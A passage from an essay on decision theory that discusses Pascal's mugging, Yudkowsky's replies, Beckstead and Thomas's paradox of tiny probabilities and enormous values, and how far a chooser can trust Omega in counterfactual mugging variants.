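Yudkowsky offers two replies. The first is that you can pay without believing the mugger. Suppose that what you saw in the sky is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth than if he isn't. Your credence rises from 1/*N* to about a billion divided by *N*, which is still practically zero, but multiplying it by *N* lives gives an expected billion lives saved. This number depends on the strength of his evidence and is the same for any large *N*, which seems reasonable. Yudkowsky still found it suspicious that someone would pay $5 while being almost certain that it would do no good.

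He preferred the second reply, that seeing the sky open would show that something was wrong with your prior. If you gave an event a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then saw strong evidence for it, you should ask whether you had worked out that probability badly instead of mechanically updating from it, since people can make mistakes about what their own assumptions imply.

The mugger tries to take advantage of this by asking you to imagine the sky opening. He gets you to admit that you would then take him seriously, and argues that your credence in his story must already be high enough for you to pay now. Yudkowsky refuses because being asked to imagine the sky opening gives him no evidence, though he would reconsider his prior if he really saw it open. In a thought experiment, by contrast, an author can stipulate that the chooser has seen something extraordinary.

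### Limiting value or ignoring small chances

You can also accept that *p* is larger than 1/*N* and still refuse to pay. One way is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. If no outcome is worse for you than losing a billion dollars, and you think there is a one in a trillion chance that the mugger is telling the truth, avoiding his threat is worth at most a tenth of a cent to you, whatever number he names. Another way is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero.

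Both have drawbacks, and Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that some drawback is unavoidable. In their main example, you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with probability 0.999. Then he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years that works less than once in 10²¹ times, and you die that night.

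They prove that any theory of how to value uncertain outcomes must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- It can be *reckless*, so that a sufficiently large prize always makes up for a tiny chance of getting it.
- It can be *timid*, so that at some point you should refuse any increase in the prize, however large, to avoid a tiny decrease in its probability.
- It can be *non-transitive*, so that the second ticket can be better than the first and the third better than the second without the third being better than the first.

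An upper limit on value makes a theory timid. Suppose that 10¹⁰ years of happy life would bring you very close to the limit, and you have to choose between two bets on a coin toss. The first gives you 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Beckstead and Thomas point out that you might have to choose the first bet, because the extra second of misery would matter more to you than all the extra happy years.

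Ignoring small probabilities leads to even stranger results. Gwern describes a friend who treats any probability of 1/20 or less as zero. If you offer to roll a 20-sided die, pay him a penny if it lands on 1 to 19, and take everything he owns if it lands on 20, he thinks he can't lose. The same bet works against a lower cut-off if the die has more sides. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) looks for a principled cut-off, but describes the choice as still somewhat arbitrary. Beckstead and Thomas construct a more careful version, which ignores only the most extreme outcomes and still uses those to break ties. It nevertheless implies that creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the cut-off is no better than creating one with a probability just above it.

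Someone who accepts recklessness instead must judge any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to be better than any certain finite reward. This brings back Pascal's wager, which Bostrom's mugger avoids by promising only finite amounts.

A leverage penalty can't help with the devil's tickets, because Beckstead and Thomas stipulate how often each ticket works, leaving only the question of what to do with a small chance. They suggest that we may dislike recklessness partly because, in real life, we would suspect a trick or wonder whether we were hallucinating. If so, someone who refuses the last ticket may be failing to accept the stipulated probability, much as participants in moral experiments substitute their own estimates for outcomes they were told were certain.

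### When trust stops being believable

The same suspicion came up in the 2009 discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging*, when readers raised the stakes. In the version where Omega asks for 15 murders instead of $100, the prize after heads would have been an explanation of how to build a safe and benevolent artificial intelligence. In another reader's version, Omega would have filled ten regions the size of the observable universe with whatever humanity would want most after heads, and it asks you to blow up our own region after tails.

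Yudkowsky objected that you would more likely be insane than facing a genuine offer. This implies only that the chance that Omega is genuine is below one half, which may not be enough to justify refusing. If you ignore how the coin landed, as people who pay Nesov's Omega do, the impostor calculation applies here too, and the threshold is again what Omega asks for divided by what it offers. If the artificial intelligence would save a billion lives, the threshold is 15 in a billion. You could be almost sure you were insane and still put the chance that Omega is genuine above that.

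With the universes, the ratio is only one to ten. If filling one region would be as good as destroying ours would be bad, you would need a credence of more than 10 per cent that Omega was genuine before accepting. Anyone who thinks insanity is a much more likely explanation should refuse.

For the 15 murders, Yudkowsky needs something besides a low credence. He cited his essay on ethical injunctions, and seems to have had in mind a rule against killing that holds even when your own reasoning tells you to break it. Such a rule makes sense for someone who might be deluded. One participant asked why a request for 15 lives should suggest insanity more than a request for $100. The simplest answer is that it doesn't have to, because a deluded person who obeys it kills 15 people for nothing, which is far worse than losing $100. The request may also be evidence of insanity, since voices that tell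 people to kill are a known symptom of mental illness.

Yudkowsky then restored the stipulation by moving the case to a world where Omega has long kept its promises, so nobody would think you were mad for believing in it. He felt much less uncomfortable with this version, particularly when he pictured other people facing similar dilemmas. He concluded that his objection, which he had thought was purely ethical, was partly social.

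The added history gives the chooser evidence that doesn't depend on one strange meeting, so a reader can more easily imagine trusting Omega. But it can't support every deal. Even if people had seen Omega keep its word about money or lives, nobody could remember it carrying out a deal to destroy the universe. And if the deal involves 3↑↑↑↑3 people and the chooser accepts a leverage penalty, no history would be long enough, because a malfunction in her own brain would always be a better explanation.

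An author can still stipulate that the chooser is certain, but whether this works depends on how much doubt the reader still has and how much doubt would change the answer. In Nesov's original case, someone who judges from before the toss should pay even if she is 98 per cent sure that Omega is a fraud or a hallucination, so a sceptical reader can still engage with the problem. If both the payment and the prize were multiplied by a billion, the credence in Omega's offer needed to justify paying would still be 1 per cent, but it would be much harder to imagine having that much confidence in the offer.
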